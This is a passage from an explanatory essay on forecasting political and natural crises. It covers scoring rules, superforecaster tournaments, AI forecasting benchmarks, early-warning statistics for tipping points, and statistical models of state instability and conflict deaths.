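A usable question therefore needs an outcome, a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened. "Will the president cease to hold office before 1 July 2027?" has the first two, but the writer still has to specify which source will settle it and whether a president who flies abroad and leaves a deputy in charge still holds office. A question about Ben Ali's fall would have needed a rule for that case, because he expected to return from Saudi Arabia.

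A good forecaster usually starts from the base rate. Suppose 2 per cent of comparable presidents lose office in any six-month period. Bread riots might raise the estimate to 6 per cent. The forecaster then revises it as news arrives and lowers it as time passes, because after three quiet months about half of the original risk is left.

Organisers can combine many people's forecasts by averaging them or by running a prediction market, where traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the president leaves office. A price of 6 cents implies a chance of about 6 per cent, and a trader who thinks the chance is 12 per cent can profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

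### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For *N* yes-or-no questions, it is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

where *pᵢ* is the forecast probability and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Tournament organisers usually average the score over every day a question is open, so a correct change of mind is worth more if it comes early. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score.

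If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

Forecasters need both calibration and discrimination to score well. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. An office that gave every government a 1 per cent chance of falling each year might be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would be useless because they wouldn't show which governments were more likely to fall.

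### The tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments. Five university teams answered the same questions on subjects such as oil prices and clashes between China and Japan. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

The project was also an experiment, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. It began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to receive no training, training in scenarios, or about 45 minutes of training in probability. They also had some volunteers work alone, others work alone but see the crowd's forecasts, and others work in online teams. Over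 two years the volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, on questions that stayed open for 102 days on average.

Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. For the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2 per cent, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. If their first-year results had been luck, they would have fallen back towards the average. They did not. The second-year scores below use the doubled scale, on which always saying 50 per cent scores 0.5:

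| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained individuals were in the last week. Everyone else was close to guessing at the start. For a warning office, this early accuracy could mean weeks of extra lead time. The experiment can't separate the effects of the superforecasters' ability, working with one another, and being told they were superforecasters.

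*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 of the project's forecasts and found that individual skill was consistent over time. Intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness and frequent updating all predicted accuracy.

The largest gain came from statistics. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and collaboration with roughly 10 per cent each, and credit better methods of combining forecasts with a further 35 per cent over a plain average. The project gave more weight to forecasters with good records and to recent forecasts, then made the result more extreme. The method converts each probability to log-odds, averages them, and multiplies by a number *a* greater than 1:

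combined log-odds = *a* × average of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

If everyone says 70 per cent, the odds are 7 to 3. Setting *a* = 2 squares the odds to 49 to 9, or 84 per cent. The reasoning is that each person stays cautious because they lack evidence that others have, so the group should be more confident than its average member.

This adjustment could be dangerous in warning work. If everyone gives a disaster a 2 per cent chance, it lowers the forecast to 0.04 per cent, by turning odds of 1 to 49 into 1 to 2,401. A warning office would need to test it on rare events before using it.

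Overall, the project's best method was on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts, and it beat the simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone by 60 per cent. That comparison was with volunteers, so it doesn't measure an advantage over intelligence agencies.

### How accurate intelligence analysts are

In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit's reports against what happened. Calibration and discrimination were both very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those most important for policy. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied.

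This is evidence against any general claim that intelligence analysts reason badly about the future. They could still miss non-linear emergencies, because the scores cover only the forecasts they chose to put in reports. A unit could score very well on 1,514 forecasts without having made one about revolt spreading from Tunisia.

Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market that the agencies ran for their own staff. The reports rarely gave numbers, so five analysts who had not written them estimated the probabilities they implied. Stastny and Lehner found that the market was more accurate.

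Mandel published a reply that weakens this result considerably. The five readers' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, were as accurate as the market's, and their revised forecasts, made afterward, were marginally better. The probabilities they attributed to the reports closely followed their personal opinions, so the study may have measured how people interpret vague prose more than how well the reports' writers could forecast.

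Vague terms for probability can also make forecasts less accurate. In 2015, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave analysts seven standard terms, the lowest being "almost no chance", for 1 to 5 per cent. Mellers told the National Academies workshop that superforecasters read the terms as covering ranges about twice as wide as the official ones. When her team rounded forecasts to seven categories, error rose by 1 or 2 per cent for forecasters in general, but by 6 to 40 per cent for superforecasters. The lowest term is also too broad for the embassy that should evacuate if the chance of collapse is above 4 per cent, because the embassy would receive the same phrase whether the chance was 1 per cent or 5.

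Prediction markets are not necessarily more accurate than a good team of forecasters. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket, with Alaska still undecided. Good Judgment grew out of the tournament project and sells forecasts. More than a third of the gap comes from Iowa, where Good Judgment's forecasters gave the winner a 52 per cent chance and Polymarket gave him 43. Races on the same night also tend to swing towards the same party, so 16 of them provide much less evidence than 16 unrelated questions.

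### Scoring a one per cent chance

Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1 per cent. One forecaster says 1 per cent and another says 0.1 per cent. By the formula above, their expected Brier scores are 0.00990 and 0.00998, so the second forecast scores less than 1 per cent worse even though it is ten times too low.

The worse forecaster will often get the better score. Over 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37 per cent chance that no disaster happens, in which case the person who said 0.1 per cent scores better. Telling the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) requires about 2,000 questions. At one question a year for each of 200 countries, that would take ten years, or longer if crises spread across borders.

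The difference between a probability of 0.1 per cent and one of 1 per cent can change a decision. The embassy should spend $2 million on preparations that would avoid a $500 million loss if the probability of that loss is above 0.4 per cent. Given a forecast of 0.1 per cent, it would not prepare. If the true probability is 1 per cent, it would save $2 million but face an expected loss of $5 million.

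A logarithmic score widens the gap. It penalises a forecaster by the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability they gave to what happened. The expected scores are then 0.056 and 0.070, so the bad forecast scores about 25 per cent worse. But nearly all the information still comes from the rare disaster, and telling the forecasters apart would take more than 1,000 questions.

Researchers can also pool forecasts from many fields and check whether events given a 1 per cent chance happen 1 per cent of the time. A recent study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were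 systematically biased. Good overall calibration is therefore only weak evidence that forecasts of a particular disaster are reliable.

Even pooling forecasts does not work for the largest risks. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median subject expert put it at 6 per cent. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap, and no scoring rule can show which group was right.

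### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, thinks the problem goes beyond scoring. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2022), he, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo argue that a single-number forecast is a poor guide to fat-tailed quantities, where a few extreme cases account for most of the harm. Epidemic deaths are fat-tailed, unlike human height.

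In a simple fat-tailed model, the chance that a disaster exceeds size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. If α is greater than 1, the average size of disasters above a threshold *L* is α*L*/(α − 1). With a threshold of one million deaths, the epidemics that pass it kill 6 million people on average if α is 1.2, and 21 million if α is 1.05. A few centuries of records aren't enough to distinguish these values reliably. If α is 1 or less, the model has no finite average, and Cirillo and Taleb estimated α for historical epidemics at below 1. The world's population limits the real figure, but the average of past epidemics is still a poor guide to the size of the next one.

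A yes-or-no question about whether an epidemic will kill more than a million people does not cover how many more it might kill. Two epidemics may each have a 1 per cent chance of passing a million deaths, although one would probably stop at two million and the other might reach fifty million. Even exact probabilities would therefore give a health minister little help in deciding how many hospital beds to build. Taleb and his co-authors argue that governments should study the extremes and act early against risks that multiply, without waiting for an accurate forecast.

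Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that governments can both improve their forecasts and prepare for extremes. They said they had never claimed to measure the tails of such distributions, and that their research had shown people could estimate the probabilities of shorter-range events more accurately. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since Taleb and Tetlock wrote a paper together in 2013 on the difference between predicting whether an event happens and being exposed to its size.

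Tetlock and his colleagues are right that the choice is a false one, but Taleb's side identifies a real gap in what tournaments measure. Forecasters can fill part of it by estimating the chances of more than 10,000, 100,000, one million and ten million deaths, which shows the shape of the tail they expect. Events at the highest thresholds are so rare, however, that those estimates are hard to score. Taleb's approach is also hard to apply, because many threats could in principle grow without an obvious limit, and a finance minister can't take every precaution against all of them. A rough probability, even one that nobody can verify, helps the minister decide which threats to address first.

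### Learning early about distant events

A question about 2031 gives forecasters no feedback until 2031. A conditional question, which asks for the probability of one event if another happens, can provide some information sooner.

For example, forecasters might give the bread-importing government a 25 per cent chance of falling by 2031 if its grain reserve drops below 30 days' supply by June, and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. If they think the reserve has a 25 per cent chance of dropping that low, the overall probability is 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 5 = 10 per cent. In June, years before the deadline, they will revise the estimate to 25 or 5 per cent. The office also learns now that the grain reserve is worth watching. But in June it can score only the forecast about the reserve, and it still won't know whether the conditional estimates of 25 and 5 per cent were right.

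Answers to conditional questions are easy to misread as advice. Suppose forecasters say a government is more likely to fall if it cuts the bread subsidy. Governments tend to cut subsidies when they are short of money, and the shortage could bring this one down even if it left the subsidy alone. The cut is then a good warning sign, but the forecast doesn't show whether cutting is a mistake. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, to study the difference between warning signs and causes with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to see what the change caused.

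A question cluster extends the idea to several short-term questions that all bear on one distant event. Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic proposed in 2020 that governments use such clusters to find out which of several scenarios they are heading into. Suppose one group of experts thinks the government is fragile and gives it a 30 per cent chance of falling by 2031. Another thinks it is secure and says 2 per cent. An official who trusts them equally starts at 16 per cent. Both groups then forecast two events for the coming months:

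| | Fragile view | Secure view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A senior minister resigns | 40% | 10% |
| Foreign reserves fall below three months of imports | 60% | 30% |

If each group regards the two events as independent, both happening is eight times as likely on the fragile view as on the secure one. If both do happen, the official should put 89 per cent of the weight on the fragile view, which raises the chance of a fall to 27 per cent. If neither happens, the chance of a fall drops to about 10 per cent.

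The method assumes that a group that is right about short-term indicators, such as ministers and reserves, is also right about revolutions. This is plausible when the same causes drive both. But in a system like Granovetter's crowd, the short-term indicators may all give no warning until the threshold is crossed, in which case the cluster would favour the wrong experts until the last moment.

### How good AI forecasters are

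An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that guides it through research, as Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A system built by the company Cassi AI, for instance, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent articles and discards irrelevant ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

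Testing such a system on past events is risky because the model's training data may include the outcomes. Instructing the model to ignore them doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis by the forecasting site Metaculus, cites a study that measured a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when models were only simulating ignorance. Search engines can also reveal outcomes by returning pages updated after the supposed date of the forecast.

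The safest tests use questions that nobody can answer yet. Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced one in *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that automatically collects new questions every day from nine sources. Half of the questions in each round come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that models can't have seen the answers in training, because the outcomes lie in the future.

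AI systems improved rapidly on this benchmark. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in October 2025, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 it reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Harford (2026) gives more recent figures in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, using an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50 per cent scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8.

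The human scores date from a single round in July 2024. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of later questions, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but its founders' experiments support it.

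There is also a subtler leak on market questions, where forecasters receive the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due and can copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the price they had been given. He found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Without the price, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 on market questions, barely better than always forecasting 50 per cent. With the price they scored 68.1, still below the roughly 71 they would have scored by copying it.

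Those basic models could not search the news, so the best systems would probably outperform them without a market price. But the finding matters for warning, because an emergency that nobody is thinking about has no market price for a model to copy.

Metaculus tests AI systems against fresh human forecasts that it hides from them. In spring 2026, it had ten of its professional forecasters answer 99 questions and compared their combined forecast with that of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The combined AI forecast scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37) in spring 2026.

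The gap narrowed again in the newest round. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Adding more systems to the team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

AI systems also do well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public. An AI system won it for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build them. So the best AI systems are now about level with the best people on questions about the next few weeks or months.

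However, the tests contain few emergencies. Typical Metaculus questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by March. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own AI systems that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for winning a tournament, but it relies on the assumption of repeatability that Kerbel blames for missed crises.

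Another successful technique, setting a minimum and maximum for forecasts, could do more harm. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 38 per cent of the prize-winning entries in autumn 2025 used such limits, which reduce the damage from a confident mistake. But a system that never put a country's chance of collapse in a given year below 2 per cent would in effect predict at least four collapses a year among 200 countries. It would also give the safest countries the same figure as one with a real 2 per cent risk.

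Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had also found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters. Both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that AI will not end intelligence surprise, because AI systems lack data on closed countries such as North Korea and learn from the past. He thinks a system trained on history would tend to repeat the CIA's misjudgment of Cuba in 1962, which he blames on the analysts' reliance on precedent. He is right about the missing data, which reasoning can't replace. But forecasting tournaments have shown that the future can be quantified with probabilities, at least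 for questions that resolve within a few months, so he goes too far when he says it can't.

### Governments as users

The agencies' internal prediction market that Stastny and Lehner studied closed in 2020 after about a decade. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later interviewed national security professionals about why crowd forecasts had never become a regular part of intelligence reports. The interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do, none of which better accuracy would remove.

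INFER, a public US platform that collects forecasts on policy questions, now operates as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The British government started an internal platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and a few allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. Public accounts of these programmes give the numbers of forecasts and participants but little evidence about which decisions the forecasts changed.

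AI could greatly increase the number of questions such a programme covers. Anthony Vassalo, co-director of the RAND initiative, said human forecasters would need months just to make a first forecast on all of its questions (quoted in a press article reposted by Guild of Scientific Troubadours as *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). The most successful AI entrants in the autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 a question. At that price, an office could ask 50 questions about each of 200 countries every week, for $14,000 a round. Quiet, low-priority countries would then get some regular attention.

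But if several offices bought forecasts from the same few models, their agreement would be no better confirmation than the circular reporting Spoor found in the NATO corps. Harford thinks much of the value of forecasting comes from thinking a question through, which officials who only read the numbers would miss. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes in which people who took part in forecasting tournaments tended to become less politically polarised.

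## Statistical models that look for approaching crises

A statistical model can process the same measurements every month for every country, or every lake, whether or not anyone is worried, while a forecaster can only answer questions that somebody has thought to ask. Some of these models are designed to detect signs that a system is losing its ability to recover from small shocks. Others compare past crises with calmer times and places to identify which conditions usually preceded the crises.

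### Slow recovery as a warning

After a storm clouds a clear lake, its plants and animals help the water clear over the next few weeks. If farm runoff gradually weakens this recovery, the water takes longer to clear after each storm. When the lake is close to turning permanently murky, it has hardly begun to recover before the next storm arrives. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Each week's reading of the water's cloudiness becomes more like the last, because much of the old disturbance remains. The readings also spread over a wider range, because disturbances pile up.

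The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregressive process. If *y* is the distance of a week's reading from normal, then

*y*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *y*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

where *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance left after a week, and *e* is a new random shock. In the long run the variance of *y* must equal *a*² times itself plus the variance of the shocks, which gives

variance = noise variance ÷ (1 − *a*²)

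| *a* | Weeks for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance, if the noise variance is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples even though the weather is no stormier. Stormier weather would raise the variance too, so researchers also check whether *a* has risen.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, brought together work from several sciences suggesting that the same statistical signals might reveal an approaching threshold in an ecosystem, a financial market or the climate. These signals are attractive for warning because nobody needs to know where the threshold is. The idea would also apply to Granovetter's crowd, where *a* would be the number of further people each extra rioter draws in, but measuring *a* would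 require a long series of small protests.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a test in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. That much notice could be useful, but the food web was already reorganising by then, so the signals detected a change under way more than they predicted one. The researchers also knew which lake to watch, and they had chosen a slow, steady pressure, which suits the method.

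### Turning a trend into a date

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to turn such signals into forecasts, mainly for the climate. It starts from the recovery rate α, which measures how fast a system returns to normal. Analysts can estimate α from the correlation *a* between readings taken a time Δ apart, using *a* = *e*^(−αΔ). The most commonly studied tipping point is a fold, where the stable state disappears. If the pressure on the system grows steadily, α² falls in a straight line as the fold approaches and reaches zero there, so an analyst can extend the line to zero to estimate when the fold will occur.

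Suppose *a*, estimated from monthly readings, was 0.5 ten years ago and is 0.6 today. The recovery rate has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51 a month, and its square from 0.48 to 0.26. If the square keeps falling at that pace, it will reach zero in about 12 years.

But the system might be approaching a different kind of tipping point called a Hopf bifurcation, where it begins to swing back and forth instead of settling. In that case α itself falls in a straight line, and the same two recovery rates imply that the tipping point is 28 years away. The analyst would also need a more elaborate model and more data to measure those rates, because the simple model can't describe such swings.

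Either estimate can also fail if the pressure eases or suddenly speeds up, if a different part of the system becomes the slowest to recover, or if a small tipping event comes before the large one. Du Plessis and colleagues add that nobody can test a warning that has no time limit. They want forecasts of whether a system will tip within a fixed period, such as the next 20 years.

### Shocks that give no notice

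Critical slowing down precedes a collapse only if the pressure builds slowly and the random shocks stay small. A large enough shock can push a stable system over its threshold before its recovery slows. A hurricane might do this to a lake, or an assassination to a government. The speed of a change can matter too. A country might absorb a doubling of the bread price over ten years but not in a week. Analysts can also predict a collapse that doesn't happen, because a system can cross a threshold briefly and still return to normal if the pressure eases soon enough.

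Short records are a more ordinary problem. With *n* readings, the standard error of an estimate of *a* is roughly the square root of (1 − *a*²)/*n*. Detecting a rise in *a* from 0.5 to 0.7, with a threshold of two standard errors of the difference, takes about 126 readings at each level. Monthly figures would have to cover more than ten years before the change and another ten after it, and a government may well fall before that much data exists.

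Researchers often calculate the indicators in a moving window and then use Kendall's τ, a number between −1 and 1, to measure how consistently they rise. Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so a long upward drift can easily occur by chance. Researchers therefore generate artificial series with similar properties but no approaching tipping point, and check how often the indicators rise as consistently in those.

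Neural networks trained on large numbers of simulated systems, some of which tip, may detect patterns that these statistics miss. According to Du Plessis and colleagues, the networks can catch more tipping events than the older indicators, with fewer false alarms and potentially earlier. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) applies one to the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. The network estimates the probability of tipping when slow pressure, random shocks and rapid change all act together, whereas the older indicators are ineffective at detecting tipping caused by the last two.

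The networks still tend to give false alarms on systems unlike those in their training data. They also sometimes give a 100 per cent probability well before the event, which is hard to interpret when the pressure might still ease. A newer technique has let networks trained only on slow pressure handle the other kinds of tipping reasonably well. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) treats deep learning as a complement to the older indicators and notes that most warning signals work only near the tipping point. That may be too late for a decision that takes ten years to carry out.

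### Collapses that happened by chance

Many tests of these signals use historical collapses, because researchers can't run experiments on events like ice ages. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how such tests can mislead. They simulated an animal population that recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a minimum size. They kept conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but some populations still died out through a run of chance losses.

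The researchers examined the readings just before 266 of these collapses. In many cases, the variance or the similarity between successive readings rose much more than in populations that survived the same conditions. A stable population always tends to return towards its normal size, so it can reach the fatal minimum only through a quick series of losses. Successive readings in such a series are close to one another and far from the average, which raises both indicators without any critical slowing down.

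At the time of the warning, a population with those readings would probably have recovered, so the fact that these populations later died out doesn't show that the signals were right. A researcher who starts from a list of collapses leaves out the populations that had similar readings and recovered.

The paper takes its title from a 1968 California case, in which the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description. A large population may still contain other people who match, so this figure isn't the chance that a matching defendant is innocent. Similarly, even if researchers find warning signals before most collapses, most such signals may be false alarms.

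Boettiger and Hastings also tried fitting an explicit model of a system approaching a fold, and it gave no false warnings in the 266 cases. This method works only if the analyst picks the right model. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings found that the usual statistics can be unreliable even when a system meets all the assumptions. The surest remedy is to repeat an experiment many times and keep the runs in which nothing happens, which is possible in a biology laboratory but not with a country's banks.

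### What unstable countries had in common

Governments have mostly tried to forecast political crises with models that learn from earlier cases. The United States Institute of Peace's *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (2008) says this effort followed the failure of country experts to predict major events. The US government set up the Political Instability Task Force in 1995, and Parus Analytics, a forecasting company, dates active use of its models to about 2005.

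*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the task force's main model. The researchers listed 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, the overthrow of democracies and the collapse of states. New episodes began in only 1.9 per cent of about 7,500 country-years. Because they were so rare, the researchers borrowed a method from medicine, where doctors compare patients who have an uncommon disease with similar people who don't.

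The researchers had suitable data for 117 episodes and matched each with three stable countries from the same region and year. For example, for an African country that became unstable in 1969, they picked three African countries that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971, then compared all four using data from 1967. Using data from two years before each crisis lets the model forecast two years ahead.

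The researchers tried many predictors, including income, ethnic diversity, inflation and oil exports, and kept four. The strongest was the type of government. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were about 37 times as high in a partial democracy with factionalism as in a full autocracy. Factionalism here means that rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. The other three were infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Infant mortality presumably stands in for poverty and weak government. The exact odds are very uncertain (the 95 per cent confidence interval for factional democracies runs from 13.5 to 101), but the ranking of countries is more robust.

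The model correctly classified 80 per cent of the onsets and 82 per cent of the stable cases, and it was still about 75 per cent accurate with data from four years earlier. It used only four variables, although the researchers had expected to need many more. A neural network did not do substantially better.

### What 80 per cent accuracy means in use

One case in four became unstable in the matched sample, compared with fewer than one in fifty worldwide, so Goldstone and colleagues ran a second test on all eligible countries from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the model using only earlier data, ranked the countries, and treated the top fifth as forecasts of instability. The model correctly forecast 18 of the 21 onsets and produced 233 false alarms.

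| | Matched sample | All eligible countries, 1995–2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases with an onset | 25% | 1.7% |
| Onsets the model caught | 80% | 86% |
| Stable cases it classified correctly | 82% | 81% |
| Alarms followed by an onset | 60% | 7% |

The model distinguished the two groups just as well, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from about three in five to one in fourteen because of the same base-rate effect as in the earlier monitoring example. It classified 81 per cent of country-years correctly. Always predicting stability would have been correct for 98 per cent of them but would have missed every crisis.

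Du Plessis and colleagues recommend a measure called informedness, which is the share of events caught plus the share of quiet cases classified correctly, minus one. Guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1, and the model scores 0.67. Because informedness doesn't depend on the base rate, it is a fair way to compare methods, but officials can't use it to work out how often an alarm will be false.

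The model is still useful for deciding where to look. It would have given an office a list of about 25 countries each year, with a 7 per cent risk of a new crisis, compared with 0.3 per cent elsewhere. That difference is a good reason to assign an analyst to a listed country that is out of the news and low on the priority list. The model is much less useful for predicting when a crisis will begin. Among the riskiest tenth of countries, a crisis began in about 11 per cent of country-years, and at that rate more than half of them would still be stable after five years.

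The second test was also easier than it looks. The researchers estimated the model's coefficients without later data, but they had chosen its four variables using cases up to 2003, a span that includes most of the test period. They later added four onsets that they had not used to choose the variables, and the model ranked three of them in the top fifth. That result is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to be conclusive.

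In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested the model on more recent years, and it performed relatively poorly. Its accuracy had peaked in the same period that Goldstone and colleagues used for their test. The Arab uprisings contributed to the decline because they broke out in autocracies, but they did not explain all of it. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. A case-based model depends on Kerbel's rule of repeatability even if its equations are non-linear, and its users may not learn that the rule has failed until the forecasts have been wrong for several years.

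### Forecasting deaths month by month

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), makes much finer forecasts. It makes monthly forecasts for countries worldwide and, within Africa and the Middle East, for grid squares that measure about 55 kilometres across near the equator. According to its *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022), the system at first forecast only whether there would be conflict, and later began to forecast the number of deaths.

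Taleb's objection to single-number forecasts applies here too. A 1 per cent chance of a massacre that kills 120 people and a 60 per cent chance of two deaths both give an expected toll of 1.2, but only the first calls for an evacuation plan. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues therefore asked entrants in the latest VIEWS challenge for probabilities across the whole range of possible death tolls (*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, 2025). Thirteen teams submitted forecasts in June 2024 for the 12 months from July, along with test forecasts for 2018 to 2023.

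The main score extends the Brier score to forecasts of numbers. For each possible toll *x*, it compares the forecast probability that deaths will be no higher than *x* with what happened (1 if the toll was no higher, 0 if it was higher), squares the difference, and adds up the results for every *x*. Lower scores are better. If a forecast gives one toll with complete certainty, its score is the number of deaths by which it was wrong.

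The organisers also scored some very simple rules, to show what a sophisticated model has to beat. These are their average scores for countries from 2018 to 2023:

| Rule | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Treat each of the country's last 12 monthly tolls as equally likely | 49.4 |
| Draw at random from all countries' tolls over the past 20 years | 56.2 |
| Forecast no deaths anywhere | 56.8 |
| Repeat the latest known month, with a little randomness | 158.2 |

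The first rule, which the organisers call Conflictology, contains no theory of war, and anyone could apply it with a spreadsheet. PRIO reported that as of February 2025 it led the rankings for both countries and grid squares, ahead of more elaborate entries, some of which used news reports or the kind of neural network behind language models. These standings were interim, and one unusual war can change the scores a great deal.

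The rule of repeating the latest month's deaths did so badly mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679. Sudden endings to wars are also hard to forecast. The forecasts for 2023 started from October 2022, just before a peace agreement in Ethiopia's Tigray war, so the rule probably projected that month's deaths through a year of peace.

### Why outbreaks are harder than continuing wars

Violence usually continues where it is already happening, so a model can look accurate without forecasting any new wars. Suppose 30 of 200 countries have fighting this month. Next month it stops in three and breaks out in two others. A forecast of no change is right about 195 countries, or 97.5 per cent, but misses both outbreaks.

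Hegre and colleagues say that even very sophisticated models tend to be "surprised by the outbreak of conflicts in previously peaceful locations". In the previous VIEWS competition, where teams forecast changes in the number of deaths, most models scored worse than a rule that always predicted no change.

A model that forecasts a continuing war can use last month's deaths, their recent trend and where they occurred. For a peaceful country, the record of deaths is all zeros, whether the peace is secure or about to end. The model must rely on conditions such as infant mortality, which change too slowly to show which month violence will start. If Kuran is right that people hide their willingness to revolt, the most important information may not be in any database.

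Models also have few outbreaks to learn from. About 87 per cent of country-months and 99 per cent of square-months in the VIEWS data have no deaths, and most of the exceptions come from wars already under way. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counted deaths over a full year, to July 2025, and found them in only 1,168 of 13,110 squares.

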